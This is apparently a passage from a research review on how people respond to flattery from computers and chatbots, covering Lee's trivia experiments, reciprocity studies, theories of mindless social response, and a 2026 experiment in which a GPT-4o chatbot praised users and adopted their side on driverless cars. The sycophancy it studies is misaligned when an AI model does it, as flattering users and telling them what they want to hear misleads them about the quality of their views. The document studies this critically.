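| Fogg and Nass, 41 students | Generic feedback | Higher | Higher |
| Johnson, Gardner and Wiles | Same game as in 1997 | No change | Experienced users tended to believe the computer |
| Chiasson, 33 adults | Neutral feedback | Higher opinion of the computer (p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
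| Chiasson, 39 children | Neutral feedback | Slightly higher opinion of the computer, not significant | No significant difference |
| Miura and Nittono, quiz, 72 students | No comments, and criticism | No significant difference from either | No significant difference |
| Miura and Nittono, guessing game, 50 students analysed | No comments, and criticism | Same as with no comments, higher than with criticism | No significant difference |
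| Bracken and colleagues, 134 students | Criticism only | Computer seemed nicer, mainly because people disliked spoken criticism | No significant difference in perceived ability |

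## Do people follow the advice of a computer that flatters them?

In several experiments by Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, participants tended to like a flattering computer more but follow its suggestions less. These results suggest the opposite of what usually happens between people, who are more willing to do what someone suggests if they like that person. Miura and Nittono, summarising the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion, add that flatterers lose this advantage when their wish to be liked is obvious. If computers worked the same way, a flattering program would gain some influence over its users unless the flattery was too blatant.

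People have also accepted advice despite having reservations about the system that gave it, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers.

### Lee's trivia game

Lee measured acceptance with a trivia game. Miura and Nittono, who adapted it for their own quiz, describe how it worked:

1. The computer displays a question with four possible answers, and the user picks one.
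2. For some questions, the computer then displays whether the answer was right. One group also sees remarks praising their performance, while the other group sees only the factual feedback.
3. For other questions, the computer disputes the user's answer instead of marking it. Users know that the computer may be wrong.
4. The computer displays the disputed question again, and the user either keeps the original answer or changes it.

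Acceptance is the number of times users change their answer after the computer disputes it. This is a better measure than asking users whether they trust the computer, because they have to give up an answer they have already chosen. It is also quite a demanding test for a computer that flatters, because a user who has just been told she is doing brilliantly is then told she may be wrong, and she could reasonably wonder which message to take seriously.

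Some of the students in Hiroshima noticed that it was odd for the computer in the game to make suggestions that might be wrong, since it marks most answers and so presumably has the right ones. This can't easily explain a difference between the flattered and unflattered groups, since both played the same game, but it might have made everyone warier than they would be with an ordinary adviser.

### More liking, less acceptance

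Lee (2008), in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, varied whether the computer flattered users, whether it appeared male or female, and whether it communicated through text with a cartoon character or through synthetic speech. The study also compared men and women. Flattery improved participants' overall impression of the computer and their opinion of its performance, but only with the text and character, and only among women.

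Flattery also made participants more suspicious that the computer's feedback was invalid, and they followed its suggestions less. Lee doesn't limit these two effects to women or to the text version. If they applied to everyone, flattery made men and people who heard synthetic speech less willing to follow the computer without making them like it more.

Lee suggests that synthetic speech suppresses social responses to computers. The same pattern appeared with gender stereotypes. Participants followed "male" computers more than "female" ones when they saw a cartoon character, but not when they heard a voice. However, only the cartoon version had a character on the screen, so the character might have encouraged social responses rather than the speech suppressing them.

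Miura and Nittono summarize Lee's results differently. They write that the flattering computer seemed more likeable and trustworthy regardless of gender, and that flattery had no effect on acceptance of its advice. Lee's own account should take precedence, especially because her next paper found the same combination of liking and rejection.

The second of two experiments in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010) again compared a flattering computer with one that made generic comments. Participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. Measuring only how much people liked the computer would not have revealed these negative effects.

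These papers' abstracts give the direction of the effects but not their size, so it's hard to say how much influence a computer loses by flattering people. In the Hiroshima quiz, flattered students also accepted fewer suggestions, but the difference wasn't significant, and students whom the computer criticised accepted about as few. Perhaps people are less inclined to follow a computer that keeps commenting on their performance, whether it praises or criticises them.

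A more recent experiment with an AI shopping assistant suggests how both effects can happen at once. In *When Flattery Backfires*, 167 people interacted online with a brand's AI agent, which recommended products and flattered them either a lot or a little. More flattery made the agent seem warmer but less authentic, and both impressions helped account for flattery's effect on whether people intended to buy. The overall effect of flattery on acceptance may therefore depend on which impression is stronger, which would help explain why experiments disagree.

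### Suspicion takes attention

In the same experiment, Lee gave some participants a second task to do while they played. Unlike the others, these participants were no more suspicious of the flattering computer than of the generic one, and no more likely to dismiss its answer.

A natural interpretation is that enjoying a compliment takes little thought, while using it to judge the computer's reliability takes more. A user has to notice that the praise is excessive, infer that a program so generous with compliments may be careless about facts, and remember this when the computer disputes her next answer. Someone occupied with another task may not complete these steps.

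It's also possible that busy participants paid less attention to the compliments. Lee reports that the negative effects disappeared but doesn't say that the extra liking did, which is weak evidence against this explanation. Either way, distraction removed the disadvantage of flattery, but this doesn't mean the flattering computer became more persuasive than the generic one.

Lee's first experiment in that paper complicates this explanation. She divided participants by "rationality", meaning their tendency to think analytically. Only people low in rationality accepted fewer suggestions when the computer flattered them. If suspicion comes from careful thought, we would expect the analytical people to be more suspicious.

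The two results may be compatible if analytical people judged each suggestion by its content. Someone trying to remember whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't need to consider the computer's flattery. Less analytical people may have relied more on a rule of thumb, such as "don't trust flatterers". Even a rule of thumb takes some attention to apply, so a second task could still interfere with it. This explanation is speculative, and the two results come from different experiments.

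Another possible explanation is that praise for doing well at trivia makes people more confident in their own answers, so they have less reason to change them. Lee did find that suspicion rose, but suspicion and confidence could both have contributed. The Hiroshima quiz gives little support to the confidence explanation, because flattered students estimated that they had answered 12.71 of the 25 questions correctly, and those who received no comments estimated 12.46. The quiz doesn't clearly support the suspicion explanation either. If flattery had made students suspicious, they should have thought fewer of the computer's seven suggestions were right, but they thought 3.46 were, compared with 2.71 in the group without comments, although that difference wasn't significant.

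Suspicion of a computer may also differ from suspicion of a person. *Machine talk*, by Chai, Li and Huang, reports five studies of shops and other services in which customers were more receptive to flattery from robots than from people. Customers thought the human flatterers were self-interested, but saw no motive behind what the robots said. Lee's participants were suspicious about the validity of what the computer told them, but they may have doubted its accuracy without suspecting a motive.

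### A human voice

If people are less likely to follow a computer that flatters them, this may be because the computer isn't humanlike enough for flattery to work. Lee's other 2010 paper, *The more humanlike, the better*, tested this by playing some participants a recorded human voice and others synthetic speech. The computer flattered half of the participants and gave the rest generic feedback. Lee also classified participants by how analytical they were and, separately, by how much they relied on intuition.

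The human voice did not strengthen the effects of flattery. It made participants rate the computer more favourably and follow its suggestions more, but only if they were less analytical or more intuitive. A humanlike feature can therefore raise both liking and acceptance in some people, while flattery can raise liking but lower acceptance, so the effects of one "friendly" feature may not apply to another.

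Later studies have found mixed results on whether people accept advice from humanlike assistants. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, studied whether people change their answers to conform with a voice assistant. In a thesis on the same work, Schreuter reports that people conformed significantly more to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text, but not significantly more than to one with the study's other voice. Speech itself may therefore have mattered more than how human it sounded.

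*AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), a Georgia Tech press release about the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni's research, describes a study in which participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's response, and decided whether to change their answers. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less they changed their answers, even though people generally rated humanlike agents better. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. The result is partly a correlation between ratings and behaviour, so it might reflect differences between the people who gave high and low ratings. But she found a similar gap between liking an agent and accepting its advice when a voice agent advised people on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them.

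Two studies of warm language, neither of which tested praise, suggest that it is also a weak way to get people to take advice. Su (2026), in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, found that supportive language increased trust based on feeling, but this trust predicted whether people followed the advice only when the risk was low. Trust in the AI's competence was the strongest predictor overall. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI was and how far it tailored its messages to the context. In every condition, 38–44% of participants switched from approving an expert decision to rejecting it after talking to the AI.

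### Does praise count as a favour?

In one early experiment, a computer's past behaviour seems to have changed what people did for it. Fogg and Nass based this reciprocity experiment on the rule that people should help those who have helped them. They randomly assigned 76 people to four groups of 19.

In the first task, the computer appeared to search the web for information that the participant needed. It gave half the participants very useful information and the other half mediocre information. In the second task, a computer asked for help building a colour palette that matched human perception. Participants could compare as many or as few colours as they liked. Half did this on the computer they had already used, and the other half on another, identical one.

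Participants who had received useful information from a computer went on to complete 11.0 colour comparisons for it on average, and spent 104.4 seconds on the task. Those who moved to a different computer completed 5.9 and spent 60.3 seconds. Both groups had received the same help, so gratitude in general or a good mood from the first task can't easily explain why participants did more for the computer that had helped them.

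The results from the groups that received poor information are evidence against familiarity with the first computer as an alternative explanation. People who stayed at the unhelpful computer made more mistakes on the colour task and were in a worse mood than those who moved to another one. Fogg and Nass call this retaliation.

The reported difference in comparisons, t = 14.60, is hardly believable, because with 19 people per group it would mean that the groups differed by nearly five standard deviations. If the figure is really the square of t, the difference would be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still large. The claim that reciprocating participants did better work is also doubtful. They averaged 4.47 correct comparisons, compared with 3.19 in the other group, but they had attempted far more. If these scores cover every comparison, the reciprocating group was right about 41% of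 the time and the other group about 54%.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated parts of the experiment in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* and could not reproduce the effect. University of Utah students ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert, and a computer then gave them information about the items. A helpful computer appeared to search 647 database entries for about 22 seconds and gave relevant facts. An unhelpful one appeared to search 89 entries in about two seconds and gave irrelevant facts, such as the history of early flashlights. The computer then asked the students to rank colours by brightness, as many times as they liked. Students did not do significantly more rankings for the helpful computer.

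Gerritsen and colleagues' study doesn't refute the original result. It had no group that moved to a different computer, and it excluded seven of its 61 participants for doing exceptionally many rankings. Those seven might have been the most grateful. The remaining 54 averaged 10.93 rankings, with a standard deviation of 11.48. With that much variation, the study would have missed a difference of five rankings about two times in three.

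The Utah experiment also happens to include something close to flattery. The helpful computer gave every student 47 out of 50 for the desert task, whatever they had done, and the unhelpful one gave everyone 13. Students in the helpful group therefore received a very favourable evaluation as well as useful information, but they still showed no clear sign of feeling that they owed the computer anything.

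Praise alone may create a weaker obligation than useful information does. A program can give a compliment without any effort, and a user who knows that everyone gets the same one has even less reason to return the favor. But people do sometimes feel obliged to be nice to someone who has been nice to them, and the people in the reciprocity experiment returned a computer's help even though it had made no real sacrifice.

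Miura and Nittono tested this idea directly, by treating praise as a kindness that users might repay. They distinguish a computer's suggestions, which ask users to change an answer, from its requests, which ask them to do some extra work. Reciprocity applies much more naturally to requests. A user might sensibly repay a helpful computer by ranking a few more colours, but it would be odd to repay it by replacing an answer they think is right with one they think is wrong. Lee's findings are therefore compatible with Fogg and Nass's, since people might do favours for a computer whose answers they don't believe.

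However, when the computer asked the students in Hiroshima for data on more animals, the group it had mostly criticised offered the most, an average of 5.38 animals. In the quiz experiment, too, the criticised students wrote the most extra questions. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they are not what we would expect if students were repaying compliments.

A better test would combine the two designs. A computer would praise the participants without helping them, and then either that computer or an identical one would ask for a favour. If people did more for the computer that had praised them, this would suggest that they repay praise as they would repay a favour. Without the second computer, a researcher couldn't tell whether people were repaying the praise or were helpful because they were in a better mood.

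### When suspicion helps

Flattery makes people suspicious, and whether that helps them depends on how good the computer's advice is. Suppose a computer disputes a user's answers to 20 questions, and in each case either the user or the computer is right. Normally, she accepts half of its suggestions, without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. After the computer flatters her, she accepts only 30%.

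If the computer is right on 15 of the 20 questions, her suspicion lowers her expected number of right answers from 10 to 8. If the computer is right on only five, it raises that number from 10 to 12. If the computer is right with probability q, rejecting a suggestion instead of accepting it changes the expected number of right answers by 1 − 2q. This kind of blanket suspicion therefore helps only when the computer is wrong more than half the time.

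Suspicion is more useful if it makes people check the computer's suggestions. A user who looks up the disputed answers can reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones, which helps her however reliable the computer is. But we can't tell from a lower acceptance rate whether people are checking more carefully or just becoming more stubborn.

It also matters whether flattery is a sign of bad advice. In an experiment like Lee's, the experimenter decides who receives compliments, so the compliments are unrelated to the accuracy of the suggestions. Participants who trusted the flattering computer less were discounting advice that was presumably as good as everyone else's. Outside the laboratory, this distrust may be more reasonable. If a program calls every essay brilliant, its opinion of an essay is worthless, and its suggestions for improving the essay probably deserve caution too. Its spelling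 corrections could still be good, because checking a word against a dictionary has little to do with judging an essay.

Distracted people who stop discounting a flattering computer's answers will do better if the answers are good and worse if they are bad. People often use software while doing something else, so they may be less suspicious of a flattering computer in everyday use than Lee's participants were when they could concentrate on the game.

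Lee's game also measures acceptance only when the computer disagrees with the user, so it doesn't test how people respond to a computer that both flatters them and agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so flattery combined with agreement may arouse much less suspicion than the flattery in Lee's experiments.

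## Why does praise known to be empty still please people?

There are at least five explanations for why people might enjoy a computer's praise after learning it is empty. They may respond to compliments out of habit, believe the computer is in some sense a person, or think of the programmer behind it. They may like hearing good things about themselves. Or they may discount the praise when they think about it but keep the good impression it first made. A satisfactory explanation should also account for the failed replications, such as the one in which Hiroshima students felt calmer after flattery but didn't like the computer more.

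### Habit

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argues that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used "mindlessness" for the tendency to notice a few cues in a situation, follow a familiar script, and overlook information that would make the script inappropriate.

In Johnson and Gardner's account, the computer communicates in words, responds to what the user types, and does a job that people usually do, such as tutoring. These cues lead the user to classify it as a social actor without noticing, and she then behaves as she would towards one. When she types a question about tusks and reads that it was clever, she feels pleased and warms to whoever said so, as she has done many times before. She could recall that the comments are random, but she doesn't use this information.

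Of the five explanations, mindlessness most directly predicts a mismatch between what people do and what they believe. People in the politeness experiment were kinder to a computer that asked about itself, then denied that they would ever do this. Nass and Moon also report that people thought a television set provided better content when it was labeled a "specialist" rather than a "generalist". They interpret this as a premature commitment to a label, which suggests that mindlessness doesn't require the machine to seem human.

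The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't predict when people will be mindless. Nass and Moon acknowledge this, according to *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022). If flattery works, we can conclude that people were mindless, and if it fails, that they were paying attention. Reeves and Nass suggested that people respond socially to media because the human brain has not evolved to tell mediated objects from real ones. That makes it harder to explain why flattery sometimes fails, since everyone has such a brain.

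People also sometimes think about what a machine says to them. The students in Hiroshima who took the quiz program's compliments as sarcasm had clearly considered how the compliments fitted their answers. Xu and colleagues cite a similar observation by Fischer and colleagues, who saw some people laugh at a robot's humanlike greeting, presumably because they found it odd.

### Mistaking the computer for someone

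In this debate, anthropomorphism means a sincere belief that the computer deserves to be treated as a person, which is narrower than the usual sense of attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human. Nass and Moon distinguish it from affection for a cherished object, such as a car its owner has named and talks to. Such affection can't explain the laboratory results, because participants had never used those computers before.

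Johnson and Gardner consider conscious anthropomorphism unlikely because most participants were experienced, university-educated computer users, who would hardly think a computer was a person. They also point out that participants denied thinking this, but embarrassment could explain the denials too.

Anthropomorphism might explain why a computer's compliment counts as a compliment at all, but it also fails to explain why the compliment pleases people who know it is empty. Even a participant who thought of the computer as a person would know that this person gave compliments at random, and would have little reason to value them.

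The same problem affects the theory that people respond to the programmer and treat the computer only as a medium. The programmer of the Animal Game wrote "ingenious" before any of the participants had typed a word, so the praise could not have been the programmer's judgment of what they typed.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the programmer theory directly. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmer. The two groups responded differently, which should not happen if people always have the programmer in mind. In a second study, Sundar and Nass replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room, whom they called a networker, and again found differences.

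This is good evidence that people don't usually treat a computer as a way of talking to a live person. It is weaker evidence against a vaguer version of the theory, in which users are dimly aware that somebody wrote the words. Telling participants that they are interacting with a programmer probably makes them think about him much more, so their responses could change even if they would have given him some thought anyway.

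### Can researchers tell habit from belief?

Later researchers questioned whether anthropomorphism has to be a conscious belief. People may automatically see human qualities in a machine while knowing that it has none. Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, called this mindless anthropomorphism and looked for it with a health website, varying how interactive the site was and whether it featured a humanlike agent.

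To measure conscious anthropomorphism, Kim and Sundar asked participants whether the website was humanlike, natural or lifelike. To measure the mindless kind, they asked how well words such as "likable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described it. Participants denied that the site was humanlike but described it in personal terms, so Kim and Sundar concluded that the anthropomorphism was mindless.

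The result depends on the quality of the second set of questions. Xu and colleagues object that a participant could think carefully before calling a website friendly. Many people would also call a café or a typeface friendly without consciously or unconsciously attributing a mind to it. Kim and Sundar acknowledged that they had directed participants to answer about the agent on the website rather than the website itself.

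Xu and colleagues tried to avoid such questions by studying how people compare technologies. They analysed answers from 834 people recruited online about 14 technologies, from hardcover books to humanoid robots. Each person saw 19 randomly chosen pairs and rated how different the two technologies were in trustworthiness and in social presence, the feeling of dealing with a social being. The "mindful" group first marked which human features each technology had, including a voice, gestures and emotions. The "mindless" group skipped this step.

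The researchers then averaged each group's ratings and used them to make a map, with similar technologies close together. The two groups' maps were almost the same, with correlations of 0.94 for social presence and 0.90 for trustworthiness. Xu and colleagues infer that the unprepared group must have considered the human features automatically.

This is rather weak evidence for mindlessness. Nearly everyone would agree that a book is more different from a talking robot than a smart speaker is, whether or not they had just thought about voices and gestures. The results would have favored the rival hypothesis only if the two maps were uncorrelated, which is hard to imagine under any theory. The correlation is also unaffected by changes of scale, so it would still have been perfect if thinking about human features had doubled every distance on the map. Finally, both groups were making deliberate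 comparisons from memory or general knowledge, and no machine was praising them at the time.

Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, propose that both processes occur, rather than treating them as rivals. They also distinguish between primary and secondary cues. A primary cue, such as a face or a human-sounding voice, is enough to make people respond socially, while a secondary cue, such as language, may or may not have this effect. This fits the inconsistent results with written flattery, but a theory that allows for both processes and for unreliable cues is hard to refute.

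### Good news about oneself

The self-enhancement explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, so they accept good news about themselves with few questions and feel warmly towards whoever or whatever gave it. Little of this explanation is specific to computers.

This would explain why, in the guessing game from Reeves and Nass's 1996 book, telling people that the feedback was random seems to have weakened the effect of criticism much more than that of praise. The mindlessness explanation doesn't predict this difference, because people also have habits for responding to insults. But it fits the Hiroshima guessing game better, since random criticism still made the computer seem less friendly.

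In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) studied good news that participants had reason to believe. Forty psychology students answered ten spoken questions in a mock job interview. They all heard the same recorded voice, filtered so that it could plausibly belong to a person or a machine. The researchers told half the students that the interviewer was a person and the other half that it was an AI program. At the end, half of each group learned that they had got the job and half that they hadn't, regardless of their answers.

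Students who got the job rated the interviewer higher than rejected students did on likeability, sociability, expertise and how well it had captured their strengths. The label made no significant difference to these ratings, as self-enhancement predicts. However, each combination of label and outcome had only about ten students, and the researchers put the statistical power for these comparisons below 0.3, so they could easily have missed an effect of the label. The study also had no neutral outcome, so the difference between accepted and rejected students may have arisen simply because the rejected students resented the interviewer.

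Self-enhancement explains the results for adults in Chiasson's study less well. After praise, they thought better of themselves and the computer, but not much better of the performance it had praised. Perhaps praise can make people feel better about themselves without convincing them that they performed well. If so, liking the computer wouldn't depend on believing the compliment.

### Two attitudes at once

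People may also hold two attitudes towards a flatterer. On this view, a compliment immediately creates a favourable impression. When the recipient realises that the compliment is insincere, she forms a second, more sceptical opinion, but the first impression remains. Psychologists call the quick reaction an implicit attitude and the considered one an explicit attitude.

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Chan and Sengupta (2010), marketing researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested how people respond to insincere flattery from a shop. In one study, described in a university publication, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured both the students' instant and more considered responses to questions about the store. Three days later, they asked the students again about their attitudes and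 whether they intended to buy anything.

Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that the advertising praised readers' sense of style, and that participants overwhelmingly recognised this as flattery meant to sell clothes. Their instant attitudes towards the store were still more favourable than their considered ones, and better predicted how likely they said they were to shop there or join the store's club. Chan and Sengupta conclude that the favourable reaction persists alongside the considered one, which discounts the flattery. Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere* quotes them as saying that the favourable reaction may be more influential after a delay and better able to withstand an attack on the flatterer.

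To find out why the quick reaction is favourable, they also had some participants first write about something in their personality that they would like to change, and others about a trait they valued. Flattery had a stronger effect on the instant attitudes of those who had criticised themselves than on those of participants who had affirmed themselves. This is probably the best evidence for self-enhancement, because the researchers changed how much people needed a compliment and the effect of the compliment changed too.

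It is less clear that people hold two separate attitudes. Few people like to admit that a leaflet has won them over, so participants with time to think may have kept their favourable attitude but given a more respectable answer. This would also explain why the instant answers better predicted what people said they would do, though it doesn't obviously explain why anyone would be franker about intending to shop at the store than about liking it.

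The theory is also hard to apply to Fogg and Nass's computer experiment. In the shop experiments, people's considered opinions fell once they had allowed for the ulterior motive. But Fogg and Nass's participants had as much time as they liked to fill in an ordinary questionnaire, and they still rated the flattering computer more highly. They may not have corrected their first impression because the computer had nothing to gain from them. The theory fits the Hiroshima guessing game more easily, since a pleasant first reaction could have made students calmer without changing their considered opinion of the computer. But Miura and Nittono didn't measure instant reactions, so this explanation is a guess.

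### Do people respond to machines as they do to people?

The idea that people respond mindlessly to computers is closely related to the stronger claim that they respond to machines just as they do to people. If social responses were entirely automatic, it should hardly matter whether people think they are talking to a person or a program. To test this, researchers have to keep the conversation the same and change only what participants believe about their partner.

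Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 undergraduates discuss a desert survival task in typed conversations, where all the replies came from the same scripts. Students who believed they were talking to a person wrote an average of 34.9 words per comment, compared with 27.9 for those who believed they were talking to a computer. They also spent longer on each comment.

The difference was much greater in what they wrote. The researchers counted remarks about the relationship, including compliments, personal disclosures, expressions of agreement and hostile comments. Participants made 11.9 of these to a supposed person and only 2.8 to a supposed program, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Yet they rated the two partners as equally expert, so believing that the partner was a machine evidently made them behave much less sociably without lowering their opinion of its competence.

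Aharoni and Fridlund's interviews show a similar contrast. Students who thought the interviewer was a person didn't rate it significantly differently from those who thought it was a program, but they smiled during more of the questions (13% compared with 8%) and filled silences during more of them (47% compared with 28%).

Johnson and Gardner review other experiments that compared how people respond when they believe they are dealing with a computer or with a person. Most found social responses of the same kind but different strength. In a study of humour by Morkes, Kernal and Nass, people found a supposed computer just as likeable and funny as a supposed person and made as many jokes to it, but they showed less mirth and made fewer sociable comments. Jettmar and Nass found an exception, in which confident people performed better when they thought a person was monitoring them and worse when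 they thought a computer was.

The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 162 studies, published up to 2024, that compared people's responses to human partners and to artificial ones that performed equally well. People rated artificial partners 0.35 standard deviations less likeable and 0.46 less competent, and treated them 0.65 less generously. But people's trust in their partners, satisfaction with the interaction and "social alignment", which includes taking a partner's advice, did not differ significantly.

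So the claim that people respond to machines as they do to people is wrong as a general rule, though it may be roughly right for some responses. The results for liking also varied widely between studies. People liked artificial partners 0.54 standard deviations less than human ones when the two looked different, but the gap was only 0.06, and not significant, when they looked alike. Only 11 studies had matching appearances, and their results are compatible with a gap of up to 0.27. Still, much of the gap in liking may come from how artificial partners look, which would matter less for a program that communicates only in text.

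None of these comparisons directly measures how well praise works. Suppose a compliment raises a person's likeability from 5 to 6 and a computer's from 4 to 5. People like the computer less with or without the compliment, but the compliment has the same effect. Testing whether praise works equally well from both would require groups told they were dealing with a person, which Fogg and Nass's experiment lacked.

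### Which explanations survive?

The table compares each explanation's predictions about how praise affects liking. Some come from the researchers, and others are inferences from the mechanism.

| Explanation | Users are distracted | Users have more computer experience | The interface is more humanlike | Users learn that the source is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlessness | Stronger effect | Stronger, because responses are more habitual | Little change, because text is enough | Little change |
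| Conscious anthropomorphism | Weaker or unchanged | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Thinking of the programmer | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Little change | Little change, because the programmer is still the source |
| Self-enhancement | Little change if they read the praise | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Dual attitudes | Considered opinion improves | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Instant reaction stays favourable |

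Conscious anthropomorphism is the weakest explanation. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found that flattery affected experienced users but not beginners, although the groups were small. Making the interface more humanlike also didn't reliably strengthen the effect of flattery. Lee found that cartoon characters improved people's overall evaluations of a computer, but neither the characters nor a recorded human voice made its flattery more effective. Her 2008 experiment is a partial exception, because flattery worked only when there was a character on the screen. The theory that people are thinking of the programmer is also unpromising, mainly because of Sundar and Nass's experiments.

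Researchers have found the distraction test hardest to interpret. Lee's distracted participants did not become suspicious of the flattering computer, which suggests that discounting praise takes effort, as both the mindlessness and dual-attitudes explanations imply. Xu and colleagues mistakenly report that distracted participants became more suspicious, and so count the result against mindlessness. Lee found that less analytical people responded more socially to the computer, but cautioned that being unanalytical isn't the same as being mindless.

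That leaves self-enhancement, mindlessness and dual attitudes, which current evidence can't clearly separate. All three could be partly true. People might enjoy a compliment because they want to think well of themselves, fail to discount it because they aren't paying much attention, and keep some of the good feeling even when they do discount it.

Repeating Chan and Sengupta's writing task before the Animal Game could help separate self-enhancement from mindlessness. If people who had just written about a trait they valued were less affected by the computer's flattery, this would support self-enhancement, since mindlessness gives no reason to expect that result. Another test would be to have the computer praise somebody else. If self-enhancement is the explanation, this shouldn't please the user and might even annoy her. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that people who see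 someone else receive an apparently sincere compliment may approve of it on reflection, but react less favourably at first because they spontaneously compare themselves with the person praised.

A simpler experiment would replace the computer with a shuffled deck of compliments. Participants would type or write their questions as before, then draw a card. A deck of cards doesn't respond to anyone and has no social role, so the mindlessness explanation predicts that the compliments would lose much of their effect, while the self-enhancement explanation predicts that they would still please people. The same experiment could test for dual attitudes by asking participants for some ratings instantly and others after reflection.

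## How do people respond to compliments from chatbots?

Compliments can make a chatbot seem more like a social partner, but they can also make it seem fake. Their effect is hard to study because a chatbot that praises its users usually also agrees with them. People who distrust such a chatbot may be reacting to the compliments, the agreement, or only the combination.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tried to separate a chatbot's stance, which is the position it takes, from its demeanour, which is the tone in which it expresses that position. A chatbot could tell someone who fears driverless cars that her concern is very thoughtful, then explain the cars' benefits. It could also drop its earlier points about the benefits and agree with her, without complimenting her.

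### An experiment on driverless cars

Sun and Wang had 224 people in the United States discuss autonomous vehicles online with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose this topic because opinions in a pilot survey were fairly evenly divided, with 45% positive and 40% negative. The chats lasted just under six minutes on average.

The chatbot always began with a neutral overview of the benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's opinion. After that, its behaviour depended on which of four groups the participant was in. The groups combined two kinds of stance with two kinds of demeanour:

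- **Stance.** The adaptive chatbot argued only for the participant's side. The consistent chatbot kept presenting both sides, whatever the participant thought.
- **Demeanour.** The complimentary chatbot was warm and used praise such as "That's an excellent point!" The neutral chatbot was professional and avoided praise and emotion.

Participants then rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. To measure authenticity, Sun and Wang asked whether its responses felt artificial, whether it seemed insincere, and whether it was pretending in order to please users. They reversed the scores so that higher numbers meant the chatbot seemed more authentic. They also measured three kinds of trust: whether the chatbot seemed reliable and expert, whether participants felt an emotional bond with it, and whether they intended to keep using it.

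The average authenticity ratings were:

| | Consistent stance | Adaptive stance |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Compliments raised authenticity ratings by 0.32 points when the chatbot stayed balanced, but lowered them by 0.54 points when it adapted to the user. The 0.86-point difference between these effects (the interaction) was statistically significant (p = 0.033).

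The separate comparisons are less secure. Sun and Wang report that the complimentary chatbot seemed significantly less authentic when it adapted (3.55 against 4.03). But judging by their standard errors, this gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and it would need to be about twice the error to be significant. The gap for the neutral chatbot is about 1.3 times its standard error. So there is moderate evidence that compliments change how people see a chatbot that adapts, but only weak evidence that adapting makes a neutral chatbot seem more authentic.

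Participants also barely noticed the difference in demeanour. Their average rating of how encouraging, warm and complimentary the chatbot was came to 4.97 in the complimentary groups and 4.81 in the neutral ones. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but it is only about one standard error, so one of the figures is probably wrong. If the averages are right, even the "neutral" chatbot seemed quite warm, and we can learn little about lavish flattery from the experiment. The contrast was much stronger in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), where researchers developed a questionnaire about how sycophantic chatbots seem. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots 1.85 standard deviations higher on obsequiousness.

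### Why the combination can look fake

Suppose you tell a chatbot that a driverless car's sensors might fail in heavy snow, and it starts to emphasise the risks. It may have changed its position because you made a good point. But if it also calls you wise and responsible, you may suspect that it is trying to please you. Sun and Wang similarly explain their result by saying that friendly signals add up, and that beyond some threshold people start to see them as a strategy.

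Participants' comments fit this explanation. One man whose chatbot was adaptive and neutral noticed that it agreed with him, but thought this was because he was "making good points". Among those who talked to the adaptive and complimentary chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism, which is nearly half if the four groups were equal in size. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

People may find a balanced chatbot's compliments easier to believe because it clearly doesn't agree with everything they say. Several participants liked that the chatbot acknowledged their views and then gave them something new to think about.

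Other explanations are possible. The complimentary chatbot's instructions also suggested "You're absolutely right!", which is agreement as well as praise, so the experiment didn't completely separate stance from demeanour. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, which Sun and Wang acknowledge could account for part of the difference.

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun argues that a change of opinion is much harder to detect when the chatbot stays neutral. This is plausible, but ratings of authenticity don't establish it. The man who thought he was making good points had noticed the agreement and didn't mind it. A better test would compare how much people thought the neutral and complimentary chatbots had changed their opinions. Sun and Wang asked about this but report the answers only by stance.

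### Did compliments reduce trust?

Sun and Wang conclude that a complimentary chatbot loses trust when it adapts to the user. The evidence for this is indirect. They don't report a comparison of the four groups' average trust ratings. They estimate how much the chatbot's behaviour changed authenticity (a) and how closely authenticity was associated with trust (b), then multiply the two:

indirect effect on trust = a × b

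Adding compliments made the indirect effect of adapting on trust in the chatbot's reliability and expertise less favourable by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The interaction between compliments and adapting lowered authenticity by 0.86 points, so each point of authenticity went with only about 0.19 points of trust.

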